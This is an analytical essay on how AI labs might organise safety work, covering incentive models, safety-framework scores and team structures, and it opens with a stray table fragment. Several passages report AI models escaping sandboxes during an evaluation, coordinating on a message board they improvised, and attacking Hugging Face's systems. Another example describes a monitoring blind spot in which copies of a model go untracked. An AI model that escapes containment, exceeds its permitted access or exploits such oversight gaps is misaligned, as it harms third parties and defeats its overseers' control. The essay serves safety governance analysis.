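| 16 | 133 | 134 | 23 | 0 |

A manager who looked only at unattended fires would prefer the fires-first policy for the first eight weeks and see no difference for another month. The protected team leaves 256 hours of fires unattended in total, 192 of them in the first four weeks. The drawback of protection is therefore largest at the start, when the team has the least to show for it and the pressure to cancel it is greatest.

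Cancelling protected time early can waste most of the effort. After two weeks, the protected team has neglected 112 hours of fires and reduced its backlog from 55 to 51. If the manager goes back to putting fires first, the backlog starts growing again, and the team has only delayed running out of time for fixes. One more protected week would bring the backlog to 49, from which the team could recover without protection, but two extra defects would be enough to make the backlog grow again.

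Real companies have faced the same early dip. When an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began a preventive maintenance programme in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, according to Repenning and Sterman. Managers there had already played a simulation game in which costs rose before they fell, so they expected the increase and carried on. Repenning and Sterman found that managers in companies without such preparation often conclude from the dip that the method doesn't work, abandon it and look for another.

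### Fires that can't wait and fixes that don't last

In the example, an unattended fire does no further damage. Real ones may create new defects, and how well the plan works depends on how many. If every 30 hours of neglected firefighting created one new defect, the 60 hours neglected in the first week would create two, and the backlog would stay at 55. At one new defect for every 20 hours, the backlog would grow exactly as it does when fires come first, so reserving time would achieve nothing and would leave fires unattended as well. Repenning and colleagues warn of a similar problem in product development, where a company that fixes only the "important" problems before a launch leaves customers dissatisfied, which puts more pressure on the next product. At an AI lab, a jailbreak can spread if nobody blocks it, whereas a complaint about slow responses may remain a single complaint.

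Some firefighting can't be postponed. In a chemical plant, staff have to repair critical equipment as soon as it breaks down, so managers who need to save money cut preventive maintenance instead. The team in the example needs more than 200 hours of fixes a week to reduce its backlog, so without outside help it can succeed only by postponing more than 20 of its initial 220 hours of firefighting. With 60 hours of outside help in the first week, falling to none after about eight weeks, it could deal with every fire. That help totals 256 hours, which is less than seven working weeks for one person. When the chemical company Du Pont studied its maintenance problems, it similarly concluded that it would have to keep repairing breakdowns while spending more on prevention, so costs would rise before they fell.

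A lab can also reduce the number of new defects, as Anthropic may have done when it froze changes to its training environments in April 2026. If no new defects arrived for a week, the team in the example could handle every fire and still cut its backlog from 55 to 46. Hiring one more full-time person would raise the tipping point from 50 open defects to 60, so a team with 55 would recover even if it put fires first, although in practice the new hire would take up some of the others' time while learning the job. Protected time is therefore most useful when a lab can't quickly add people or slow the work that creates defects.

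The fixes also have to last. If more than one in six of the 12 weekly fixes failed, the backlog would grow despite the protected time. This could easily happen at a lab where each new model changes the system a fix was meant to repair, or where people keep finding ways around new safeguards.

Some safety work doesn't save the team time even when it succeeds. The monitoring tool that the engineer left half built while she dealt with an outage would not prevent outages, and once it was running, somebody would have to answer its alarms. If no model misbehaved for a year, a team with the tool would have had more work than a team without it. The capability trap gives no reason to expect that such a tool will save the team as many hours as it takes, so the lab would have to justify those hours by the harm the tool might prevent. But this kind of work may need protection even more than work that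 saves time, because skipping it doesn't cause a growing number of emergencies that would make people notice it is missing.

### Whose hours to protect

The team in the example could reserve 240 hours for fixes either by assigning six of its ten people to them full time or by having all ten work on them three days a week. The arithmetic is the same if everyone is equally good at both kinds of work.

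The people who handle urgent problems often know things that a separate improvement team would have to learn from them. At the Lima refinery, a team stopped the plant from burning off butane as waste, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000. Members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years but believed they had no time or resources for improvement. Outside specialists would probably have needed longer just to find the problem. This favours giving existing staff protected time, at least for faults they already understand, but it is only one case, and the refinery had reason to publicise it.

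Creating separate jobs doesn't necessarily free any time. One company in the 2001 study appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow a new development process. If the engineers lacked time to learn the process, as engineers at another company in the study said they did, more supervision would not have helped. A lab could make the same mistake by hiring safety reviewers without setting aside time for engineers to act on their findings.

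Protected time needs a rule that managers can't easily set aside. Repenning and colleagues favour strictly limiting the number of projects that can enter the design stage and cancelling any that arrive with unfinished planning. They expect that managers who have discretion to add projects will use it, which would put the company back where it started. Letting managers suspend protected time in an emergency invites the same abuse, since there will nearly always be an emergency in the first weeks.

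Protecting time for safety work requires someone who can refuse when a manager asks for the hours back. The head of the team could do this if the lab's leaders have told her to protect that time and don't penalise her for urgent problems that go unaddressed as a result. She would need an independent reporting line only if those leaders were themselves likely to give way when a launch was at stake.

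## The case for separate jobs and reporting lines: incentives and independence

Reserving hours for safety work doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. An engineer whose promotion depends on a product launch could spend two protected days a week on her monitoring tool and still save her best ideas for the launch. She might also decide the tool was good enough sooner than someone with no launch to worry about. Supporters of separate jobs and reporting lines want labs to change what they reward people for, as well as how people divide their time.

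### One worker with two tasks

Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which an employer can't see how hard a worker is trying and has to base pay on results. The standard models gave the worker one task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

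At an AI lab, shipping resembles the basic skills, since a model either comes out on the planned day or doesn't. Safety is harder to measure, because a year without an accident may reflect careful work or luck. Applied to an engineer who does both, the model has these parts:

- t₁ and t₂ are her effort on shipping and on safety.
- B(t₁, t₂) is what that effort is worth to the lab, and C(t₁, t₂) is what it costs her in tiredness and lost free time.
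- x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ is shipping as the lab measures it. The term ε₁ is luck, such as an outage that delays a launch, and σ₁² is its variance. The lab has no measure of safety.
- α₁x₁ + β is her pay, where β is a fixed salary and α₁ is the bonus for each unit of measured shipping.
- r is how strongly she dislikes uncertain pay.

She puts effort into shipping until a little more would cost her as much as the bonus pays. The lab allows for this and chooses the bonus that makes B − C − ½rα₁²σ₁² as large as possible. The last term is the cost to her of a risky income, which the lab has to make up in salary if it wants her to stay. If she does some of both tasks, the best bonus is:

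α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the lab of one more unit of effort on shipping and on safety. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as she does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder extra shipping makes the next unit of safety work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of safety effort she drops for each extra unit of shipping. The numerator is the value of more shipping minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further when luck plays a large part in the measured result.

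As an invented example, let B₁ = 10, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5 and rσ₁² = 1. If a unit of safety effort is worth 8 to the lab, the best bonus is 6/1.75, or about 3.4. At 20 the best bonus is zero, and above 20 it is negative, which means the lab would do best to pay people less the more they shipped.

The formula gives the opposite result when C₁₂ is negative, meaning that doing one task makes the other easier. An engineer who has just built a training environment may find it quicker to check than anyone else would. Rewarding her for building environments would then lead her to check them more too.

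Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a simpler case, in which the tasks draw on the same pool of effort and the worker doesn't mind how she divides it. Suppose the engineer will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and will spend 28 of them on shipping and 12 on safety if the lab asks her to. The lab then adds a bonus for shipping, however small. She may now work 42 hours, but she spends all of them on shipping because an hour of safety work earns her nothing extra. If a model shipped without any safety work is worthless to the lab, a fixed salary is better for the lab than any shipping bonus.

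Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail, which a hurried builder would neglect. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

Most engineers do care how they divide their time, and some would keep working on safety whatever the bonus. A modest reward for shipping would probably shift only some of their effort, as in the general formula. The reward need not be cash, since a promotion or the chief executive's thanks may have the same effect. But Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so it is less suited to careers.

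### Splitting the jobs

If one person does both safety work and shipping, the lab can protect safety only by weakening the reward for shipping. Splitting the tasks between two people removes this trade-off. Suppose two engineers on fixed salaries each spend 20 hours a week on safety and 20 on shipping. The lab could instead assign all 40 hours of safety work to one engineer and all the shipping to the other, with a bonus for shipping. If the second engineer worked 46 hours a week to earn the bonus, the lab would get six more hours of shipping and lose no safety work.

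Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for two equally able workers and many small tasks. The employer should give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that two people should never be responsible for the same task, because each would bear the risk of an unlucky result and the employer would have to compensate both for that risk.

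The model also supports keeping safety staff away from launch work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that banning personal business during working hours makes most sense where the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a reason to get back to selling, but an official on a fixed salary has no similar reason to get back to work. An employer may even do well to ban a valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if people would spend too long on the valuable one. Helping with a launch could easily be such an activity for a safety researcher, since it is useful and brings quick thanks.

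Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks into jobs this way. A factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when both are part of the same physical action. Taking care is also part of writing a training environment, so the model gives less support for making that kind of safety work a separate job.

The model has no middle managers, so it doesn't directly support separate reporting lines. But in a real lab, a worker's manager decides much of the reward for her efforts. If a safety tester reports to someone whose own promotion depends on the launch, that manager has a reason to favour testers who finish quickly and find little. Even on a fixed salary, the tester then has an incentive similar to a bonus for shipping.

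### Two advocates instead of one investigator

A lab also needs someone to gather evidence before it decides on a release. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one person who investigates both sides of a question with two people who each argue for one side.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model to selected customers. Evidence that the model's safeguards work would favour releasing it to everyone, while evidence of a dangerous ability would favour holding it back. If the lab has neither kind of evidence, or both, it sticks to its plan. Looking for either kind takes effort and succeeds with probability x. The lab's leaders can't tell how thoroughly anyone has looked, so they base rewards on the final decision.

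Under these conditions, a single investigator gets credit when her work changes the plan. If x is 60% and she looks only for dangers, she has a 60% chance of changing it. If she also tests the safeguards, she may find both kinds of evidence, which cancel out. Her chance of finding exactly one kind is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The second search would take more effort and make her less likely to get credit. Rewarding her when the lab keeps to its plan wouldn't help, because she could earn that reward by doing nothing. When x is above one half, no reward based only on the decision will lead her to do both searches.

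Now suppose the lab gives the searches to two people, and rewards one if the lab opens the model to everyone and the other if the lab holds it back. When both search, each has a 24% chance of earning the reward, and someone who doesn't search has no chance. If a search takes K in effort, a reward of K/[x(1 − x)], or about 4.2K, is enough to get each of them to search.

With a lower x, the lab can get one person to do both searches, but it has to pay more. If x is 30% and the lab can't fine her for finding nothing, she would need about 8.3K each time the plan changed, which averages 3.5K per release. Two advocates would cost an average of 2K per release.

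These results depend on the leaders being unable to reward the evidence itself. If they could pay K/x for each useful finding, one investigator would be willing to look for both kinds. Labs can do some of this, because experienced staff can often tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators. Researchers who already worry about a model's dangers might similarly need little extra reward to look for them.

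The two theories imply largely similar staffing for a release. One team would make the case for shipping and another would look for dangers. Each task would have a single owner, and the decision-maker would belong to neither team. The theories differ on how to pay the team that looks for dangers. Dewatripont and Tirole would reward it when the lab holds a model back. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests something close to a fixed salary, because the quality of the search is hard to measure. A fixed salary seems safer if the team already cares about the work, since a reward for stopping launches would tempt people to stop harmless ones.

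The decision-maker also has to hear both sides directly. If one executive settles disagreements before they reach the company's other leaders, as could happen at OpenAI, those leaders won't know how strong the losing case was.

### The conflict of interest

Critics of the labs worry about both how hard people look for evidence and how they judge it. Someone who gains from a launch may sincerely read unclear test results as reassuring, and even a manager who reads them correctly may make the wrong decision for the lab.

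Suppose a lab gains 10 by shipping a model on time and loses 100 if the model proves dangerous. It should ship only if the chance of danger is below 10%. A launch manager gets full credit for shipping but expects only a fifth of the blame for any harm, perhaps because it would appear after she had changed jobs. She therefore benefits from shipping whenever the chance is below 50%. If she correctly concludes from the tests that the chance is 20%, she will still ship, against the lab's interest.

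Having a separate reviewer judge safety can create the opposite bias, toward caution. If the reviewer gets all the blame for a dangerous release and only a tenth of the credit for a timely one, he will object unless the chance of danger is below 1%. At 5%, he will try to stop a release that the lab should ship, given its own gains and losses. This is a reason to let him challenge the launch manager in front of someone who is more affected by both outcomes. But a dangerous release may harm the public much more than the lab, in which case the reviewer's caution may serve the public better than the lab's threshold.

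Jan Leike's reasons for leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had more to do with priorities. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had come second to products. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was becoming harder to do. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its capacity into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment.

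OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own staff and leaders and a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power. It still depended on executives who were also responsible for products, and by Leike's account it lost out. If he was right, separate jobs were not enough, and the team needed a budget that those executives couldn't reduce. But Leike was arguing for his own team, as any head of research might, and OpenAI's leaders may have honestly disagreed with him about how urgent the work was.

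### How twelve companies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) examined whether AI companies had promised the kind of oversight that would limit such conflicts. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had already rated companies' frameworks. They assessed the documents in which twelve companies set out how they would manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a percentage score with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

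Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. It would have reached 54% overall, with these scores in the four areas:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
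| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had the widest gap. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still developing. If so, companies could improve their oversight without waiting for new research.

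The twelve companies scored especially badly on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

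These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a risk officer's post in detail, although the last person known to hold that post also had operational work to protect. The scores are a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

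Vague wording in these documents matters more now that some of them have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A promise only to consider a pause gives a regulator very little to enforce.

### Rewarding safety staff for the wrong thing

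Giving safety work to separate people doesn't make it easier to measure. A lab may judge their productivity by counting reports or completed evaluations, and the problem of two tasks then reappears inside the safety team. Its members can run familiar tests and file ten reports, or spend the same month looking for a danger nobody has thought of and perhaps find nothing. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. The reason isn't clear from the documents, but a team whose managers counted reports would have little reason to fill that gap.

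People may also manipulate a measure directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own rating. A safety team could do something similar by splitting one finding into five reports or by choosing tests it knows will produce a result.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy would be to keep bonuses weak inside the safety team too. A lab would then rely on people's interest in the work and on senior colleagues who can judge its quality. Those colleagues can be wrong, but they can give credit for a careful search that finds nothing, which a count of reports would miss.

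### Shares in the company

AI labs commonly pay staff partly in shares, and a separate reporting line doesn't change that. Suppose a head of safety owns shares worth $5 million, and delaying a model would lower the share price by 2%. The delay would cost her $100,000, even if her manager had no stake in the launch.

Shares can also encourage care. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants run by franchisees with similar ones run by salaried managers. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while the managers typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future returns, so she has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. An employee with shares similarly loses money if a reckless launch damages the lab's reputation, but she usually owns too little of the company for this to have the same effect.

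Shares may therefore bring a safety reviewer's interests closer to the lab's long-term interests, but the public's interests are different, because a shareholder can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many people a model harms. A lab could pay its reviewers entirely in cash or use outsiders who own no shares, as Anthropic requires for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Paying only in cash might make it hard to recruit people who could earn far more in another team.

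### Advocates who exaggerate or conceal

Advocates have a reason to withhold evidence that hurts their case. In Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model this doesn't matter, because each advocate can find evidence only for her own side. But a researcher looking for dangers may discover that a safeguard works better than expected, and she gains nothing by reporting it. If the launch team hasn't found the same evidence, the lab may keep a restriction it would have lifted had it known. An impartial investigator would have less reason to hide the result.

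Advocates may also overstate their findings. Leaders who expect this will discount every warning, including the accurate ones. A lab that uses advocates should give both teams access to the same data, because it is more difficult to exaggerate when the other team can see the raw test records and repeat the test. Concealment is harder to prevent, because people can't ask to see a test they don't know about.

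Adding an opponent doesn't always produce more evidence either. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) studied biased experts who spend resources to gather information and can then hide it. Under their assumptions, each expert gathers less when others gather more, and a decision-maker may be better off with one biased expert than with several, even if the others have the opposite bias. Dewatripont and Tirole reached a more favourable conclusion partly because their decision-maker promises in advance to pay according to the outcome. A lab that appoints a sceptic without deciding how to reward them may not get the benefits Dewatripont and Tirole describe.

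Fixed rules are another way to limit the problem. Palumbo, comparing legal systems, argues that when a decision-maker has little discretion, an unbiased investigator can gather the evidence and report it truthfully. A lab could similarly commit to delay any model that exceeded a set score on a dangerous-capability test, and have a neutral team run the test. The disadvantage is that the rule would apply even when the score was misleading.

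Whether adding reviewers helps may also depend on what they stand to lose by speaking up. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that each additional person makes the others less willing to disclose information when disclosing it hurts them, and more willing when concealing it does. A safety researcher who expects a warning to damage her career may therefore stay silent in the hope that a colleague will speak. A lab with such researchers could appoint more reviewers and hear less from each of them, unless it first made warnings safer to give or silence riskier.

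## The case for placing safety work inside development teams

A separate safety team usually depends on developers to fix the flaws it finds, and the developers may not hear about a flaw until a week before launch. Supporters of integration would put safety researchers in the development team from the start, so they can raise problems while the developers are still making the relevant decisions.

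### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made this case in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety. In a memo quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had made release cycles much shorter, and so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told *Wired* that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and shape decisions earlier, according to Engadget.

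If an independent team needs three weeks to review each model, the review takes up about a ninth of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week one. In the shorter cycle, developers will have made many decisions about the next model before they hear what was wrong with the last one.

A lab may also need safety work at different stages of development over time. Gizmodo suggested this as a generous reading of OpenAI's repeated reorganisations, since the industry is young and a test that is sensible now may later become an unnecessary bottleneck. Its less generous reading was that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, though it acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of this.

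Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2024, after the company moved the Superalignment team's remaining members into its wider research teams. They told the technology news site The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Superalignment's methods would be useful only if the people training future models adopted them, and those people might be more willing to do so if they had worked with the inventors.

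Three months after the move, a former researcher said that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This doesn't show that integration drove them out, since the team's leaders had resigned before the move and others may have shared their complaints. According to a *Wired* report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), the 2026 reorganisation was "messy", and the teams overseeing alignment were in the middle of it when OpenAI's models turned out to have escaped their sandboxes.

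### Builders know where the hazards are

People rarely do a job exactly as its written procedures describe. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) call the official version "work as imagined" and the real one "work as done". They want safety staff to spend time watching everyday work, because someone who only reads the procedures will miss the ways people adapt to shortages, surprises and deadlines.

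An AI evaluation can have similar hidden problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised. Some models that couldn't solve their tasks tried increasingly risky approaches and eventually attacked other companies' systems.

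The people who ran this evaluation were probably best placed to notice that more than a fifth of the tasks might be impossible, and to ask how a very persistent model would respond to them. A reviewer who saw only an overall score would have had less reason to ask.

But people who know a system well can overlook its weaknesses. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models escaped by combining flaws nobody at the company knew about. Builders tend to test for the failures they imagined when designing a system, so an outsider may think of others. Builders' knowledge also helps only if they pass it on. One OpenAI team saw some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July didn't know how significant it was.

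### Early changes cost less than late vetoes

To make models less likely to persist with impossible tasks, OpenAI is expanding its use of automatic graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Developers can add such a grader while writing a training environment. After the July incident, OpenAI had to quarantine the model mainly responsible, pause some training, postpone its largest planned run and move staff to safety and security. Better graders might not have prevented the incident, but they would almost certainly have required fewer resources than the response to it.

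Research on construction also supports early involvement. Lingard and colleagues found in 2015 that precautions were more effective when people considered safety earlier in a project, according to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from RMIT University in Australia. Managers often miss this opportunity. In Quebec, Brun and Loiselle found that managers regularly asked safety staff for technical advice but rarely consulted them on strategic matters such as choosing machinery.

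Early precautions do not always save time, because developers take them against hazards that may never appear. If preventing a hazard at the design stage takes 4 days and fixing it after training takes 30, prevention saves time only when the chance of needing the later fix is above 4/30, or about 13%. A team that listed 50 such hazards would need 200 days to prevent them all, so it would have to choose among them, and some would reach the finished model.

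Someone therefore still needs the power to stop a release. That power also makes early advice more effective, because developers have a reason to listen to a reviewer who can later block the launch. An independent reviewer could give this advice without joining the development team, by attending design meetings and reading the code, as long as the lab gave her access and enough time.

### Whoever creates a risk should own it

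A team has little reason to create fewer risks if it can leave them for others to handle. If it has to build the safeguards itself and answer for any failures, it has to consider risk when it plans the work. Workplace safety specialists have long worried about managers passing on this responsibility. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, an international framework for safety jobs avoids the title "safety manager" because it might suggest that line managers could hand responsibility for safety to someone else.

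OpenAI had better safeguards on the models its customers used than on the models in its July evaluation. It used classifiers and automatic reviews for its products and monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but it applied none of this to the evaluation. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

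If one person had been responsible for everything the models did during the evaluation, she would have had a strong reason to ask which safeguards covered it. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether anyone had that responsibility.

But the owner of a risk rarely bears all the harm. Hugging Face suffered much of the damage in July, although it had no part in the evaluation. If the owner also has a launch to deliver, she faces the multitask problem and is likely to put less effort into safety.

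### Somebody else's job

A separate safety team can encourage everyone else to stop thinking about safety. Hale (1995), whose work the Safety and Health Innovation Network summarises, described three roles that safety staff play for managers. An expert knows more about a hazard than the manager does. A coordinator takes on safety tasks because she has more time, which lets the manager pay less attention and treat safety as "someone else's job". A controller carries out checks that managers would probably not do well on their own initiative, and the controller and managers may end up in a cycle of blame and evasion.

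An alert about a misbehaving model can go unanswered if researchers leave it to security engineers, who may assume that the researchers expected the behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its monitoring system now sends alerts to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Researchers therefore share responsibility for containment, and the 30-minute limit gives them less room to delay it.

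If a lab breaks up its safety team, however, safety may become nobody's job. Suppose it replaces one full-time safety researcher with ten developers who each spend half a day a week on safety. The planned hours are the same, but all ten developers may skip their half-day in the week before a launch. The full-time researcher has no launch work to interrupt her safety work, and her absence would be easier to notice.

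### Safety staff with paperwork but little influence

Other industries have employed safety specialists for decades, and research on them gives some support to critics of separate teams. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish between "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, and "the safety of work", which is whether it prevents injuries. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It is very hard to demonstrate that a company has prevented injuries, so evidence of activity takes the place of evidence that people are safer. To stay in business, a company must convince regulators and others that it is doing enough, and even an activity that prevents nothing may help it do so.

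An AI lab could similarly publish a long evaluation report that reassured regulators but changed nothing about the model. In discussing the argument for splitting up OpenAI's Preparedness team, TNW noted that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Rae and Provan's paper sets out a theoretical model, though, so a lab can't use it to measure how much of its own safety work is for show.

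In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied how safety staff spend their time. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher observed work for more than 240 hours. The professionals often couldn't explain the objective of a task. They concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social activities, and the researchers found an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers.

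A much larger survey by Hale and Guldenmund, covering 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, found that common tasks included checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan and colleagues cite this survey and conclude that there is still no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety at their organisations. They partly blame the separation of safety programmes from the organisation's main work. They also think safety staff avoid investigations that raise more questions than they answer, because every open question looks like a failure to manage safety.

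Safety professionals may be effective despite the lack of compelling evidence. Serious accidents are rare at most sites, and companies with more dangerous work may hire more safety staff, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The 2019 ethnography is also weaker evidence for integration than it first appears. The 12 professionals it studied were closely aligned with line managers, whose objectives took priority over safety advice. They may have produced paperwork because they had too little independence, in which case moving them closer to those managers could have made the problem worse.

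Integration could still give safety staff more influence. The Safety and Health Innovation Network describes a French survey in which 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. In Australia, managers found a well-reasoned case more persuasive than an appeal to the rules. Safety staff at a large French construction company built relationships with senior colleagues to gain access to decisions about purchasing and design. A safety researcher who works beside developers every day can build such relationships more easily and will know enough about the project to make a good case.

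### Who sets the priorities of embedded staff

The most serious objection to integration is that embedded safety staff may need to delay the schedule of the manager who sets their priorities. After OpenAI's July reorganisation, critics argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web. The faster releases Chen mentions make the problem worse, since shorter cycles put more pressure on both the manager and her staff.

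According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, safety staff who report to a project manager may hesitate to raise concerns that reflect badly on that manager. They can also become "captured" and spend their time on documents that protect the manager instead of on protecting workers. Grayham (1987) found that the control employers and managers had over safety practitioners largely explained differences in what the practitioners did and how well they did it.

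Hinze (2002) found that American construction projects had more accidents, on average, when the safety professional reported to the site manager than when they reported to a senior safety manager or to head office. This is weak evidence, and the Safety and Health Innovation Network, which cites the study, acknowledges that there is very little research on the question. Companies with safety managers at head office may be larger or more careful in other ways. A building site is very different from an AI lab, where a single failure could affect people around the world.

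A specialist who reports to a head of safety but works among developers might still become reluctant to upset the people she sees every day. Safety coordinators on Danish construction projects, for example, felt torn between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser".

Even researchers who criticise detached safety bureaucracies want safety staff to have some independence. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, David Woods, who co-wrote *Safety II professionals*, proposed that a safety organisation should be involved, informed, informative and independent. Embedding safety staff in a development team helps with the first three but makes independence harder to keep.

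### How a lab could test integration

Supporters and critics of integration expect different results, so a lab could check their predictions against its own records. It would need a named owner for each major hazard, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its sandbox. TNW's report on the breakup of Preparedness noted that a named team had previously been responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that regulators, reporters and staff could hold that team to account. If each hazard had a named owner, they could hold that person to account without a central team.

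The lab would also have to record every safety objection, who raised it and at what stage, what change they wanted and what the manager decided. Suppose safety staff raised 20 objections in the year before integration, 4 of them before training began, and managers acted on 10. If staff raised 20 equally serious objections the following year, 14 of them before training, and managers acted on 15, Chen's argument would look strong. If staff raised only 3, they might have solved problems informally, or they might have stopped speaking up. Staff should record each objection before discussing it with their manager, who could otherwise talk them out of it and leave no record.

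A published count of launches delayed for safety reasons would let outsiders check some of this. It should include the total number of launches, the length of each delay and who asked for it. A low count could mean that developers were fixing problems earlier or that safety staff were giving way to managers. Outside evaluators' findings and any serious problems discovered after release would help show which. As a simpler check, TNW suggested seeing whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it.

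Serious incidents are rare enough that a year of these figures might not settle the argument. The lab would also need comparable figures from before the reorganisation, so it should start keeping records before it moves anyone.

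## The case for mixed arrangements: owners, challengers, auditors and workload limits

A development manager can be responsible for a risk without being the only person who judges how well she has handled it. In a mixed arrangement, her team fixes its own models because it knows them best. People she doesn't manage challenge the fixes and check that she followed the lab's rules. Some mixed arrangements also limit the hours a team spends on urgent work, so that it has time to act on good objections.

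### One monitoring gap, three lines

The best-known mixed arrangement is the three lines model. Schuett explains that companies adopted it because several teams, such as legal, compliance and cybersecurity, now share responsibility for risk and can easily duplicate work or leave gaps. The model's three numbered groups are easier to think of as owners, challengers and auditors.

Suppose an engineer finds a gap in the lab's monitoring system ten days before a launch. When the model hands part of a task to a copy of itself, the system loses track of the copy, so no alarm would go off whatever the copy did.

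The owner is the team launching the model. The engineer changes the system to track copies, then tests it by having a copy try to open a forbidden file. The alarm goes off, and she records the gap as closed. If the fix later fails, her manager will be held responsible.

The challenger is a safety specialist outside the launch team. She can help the engineer design the fix, but she also has to look for its weaknesses. She tries the test with 50 copies running at once, and the alarm fails. The launch manager wants to ship on time and repair the alarm afterwards, while the specialist wants to limit the number of copies until the repair is ready. They both make their case to an executive. Under the three lines model, the specialist's job is to object, but the lab has to decide separately whether she can block the launch.

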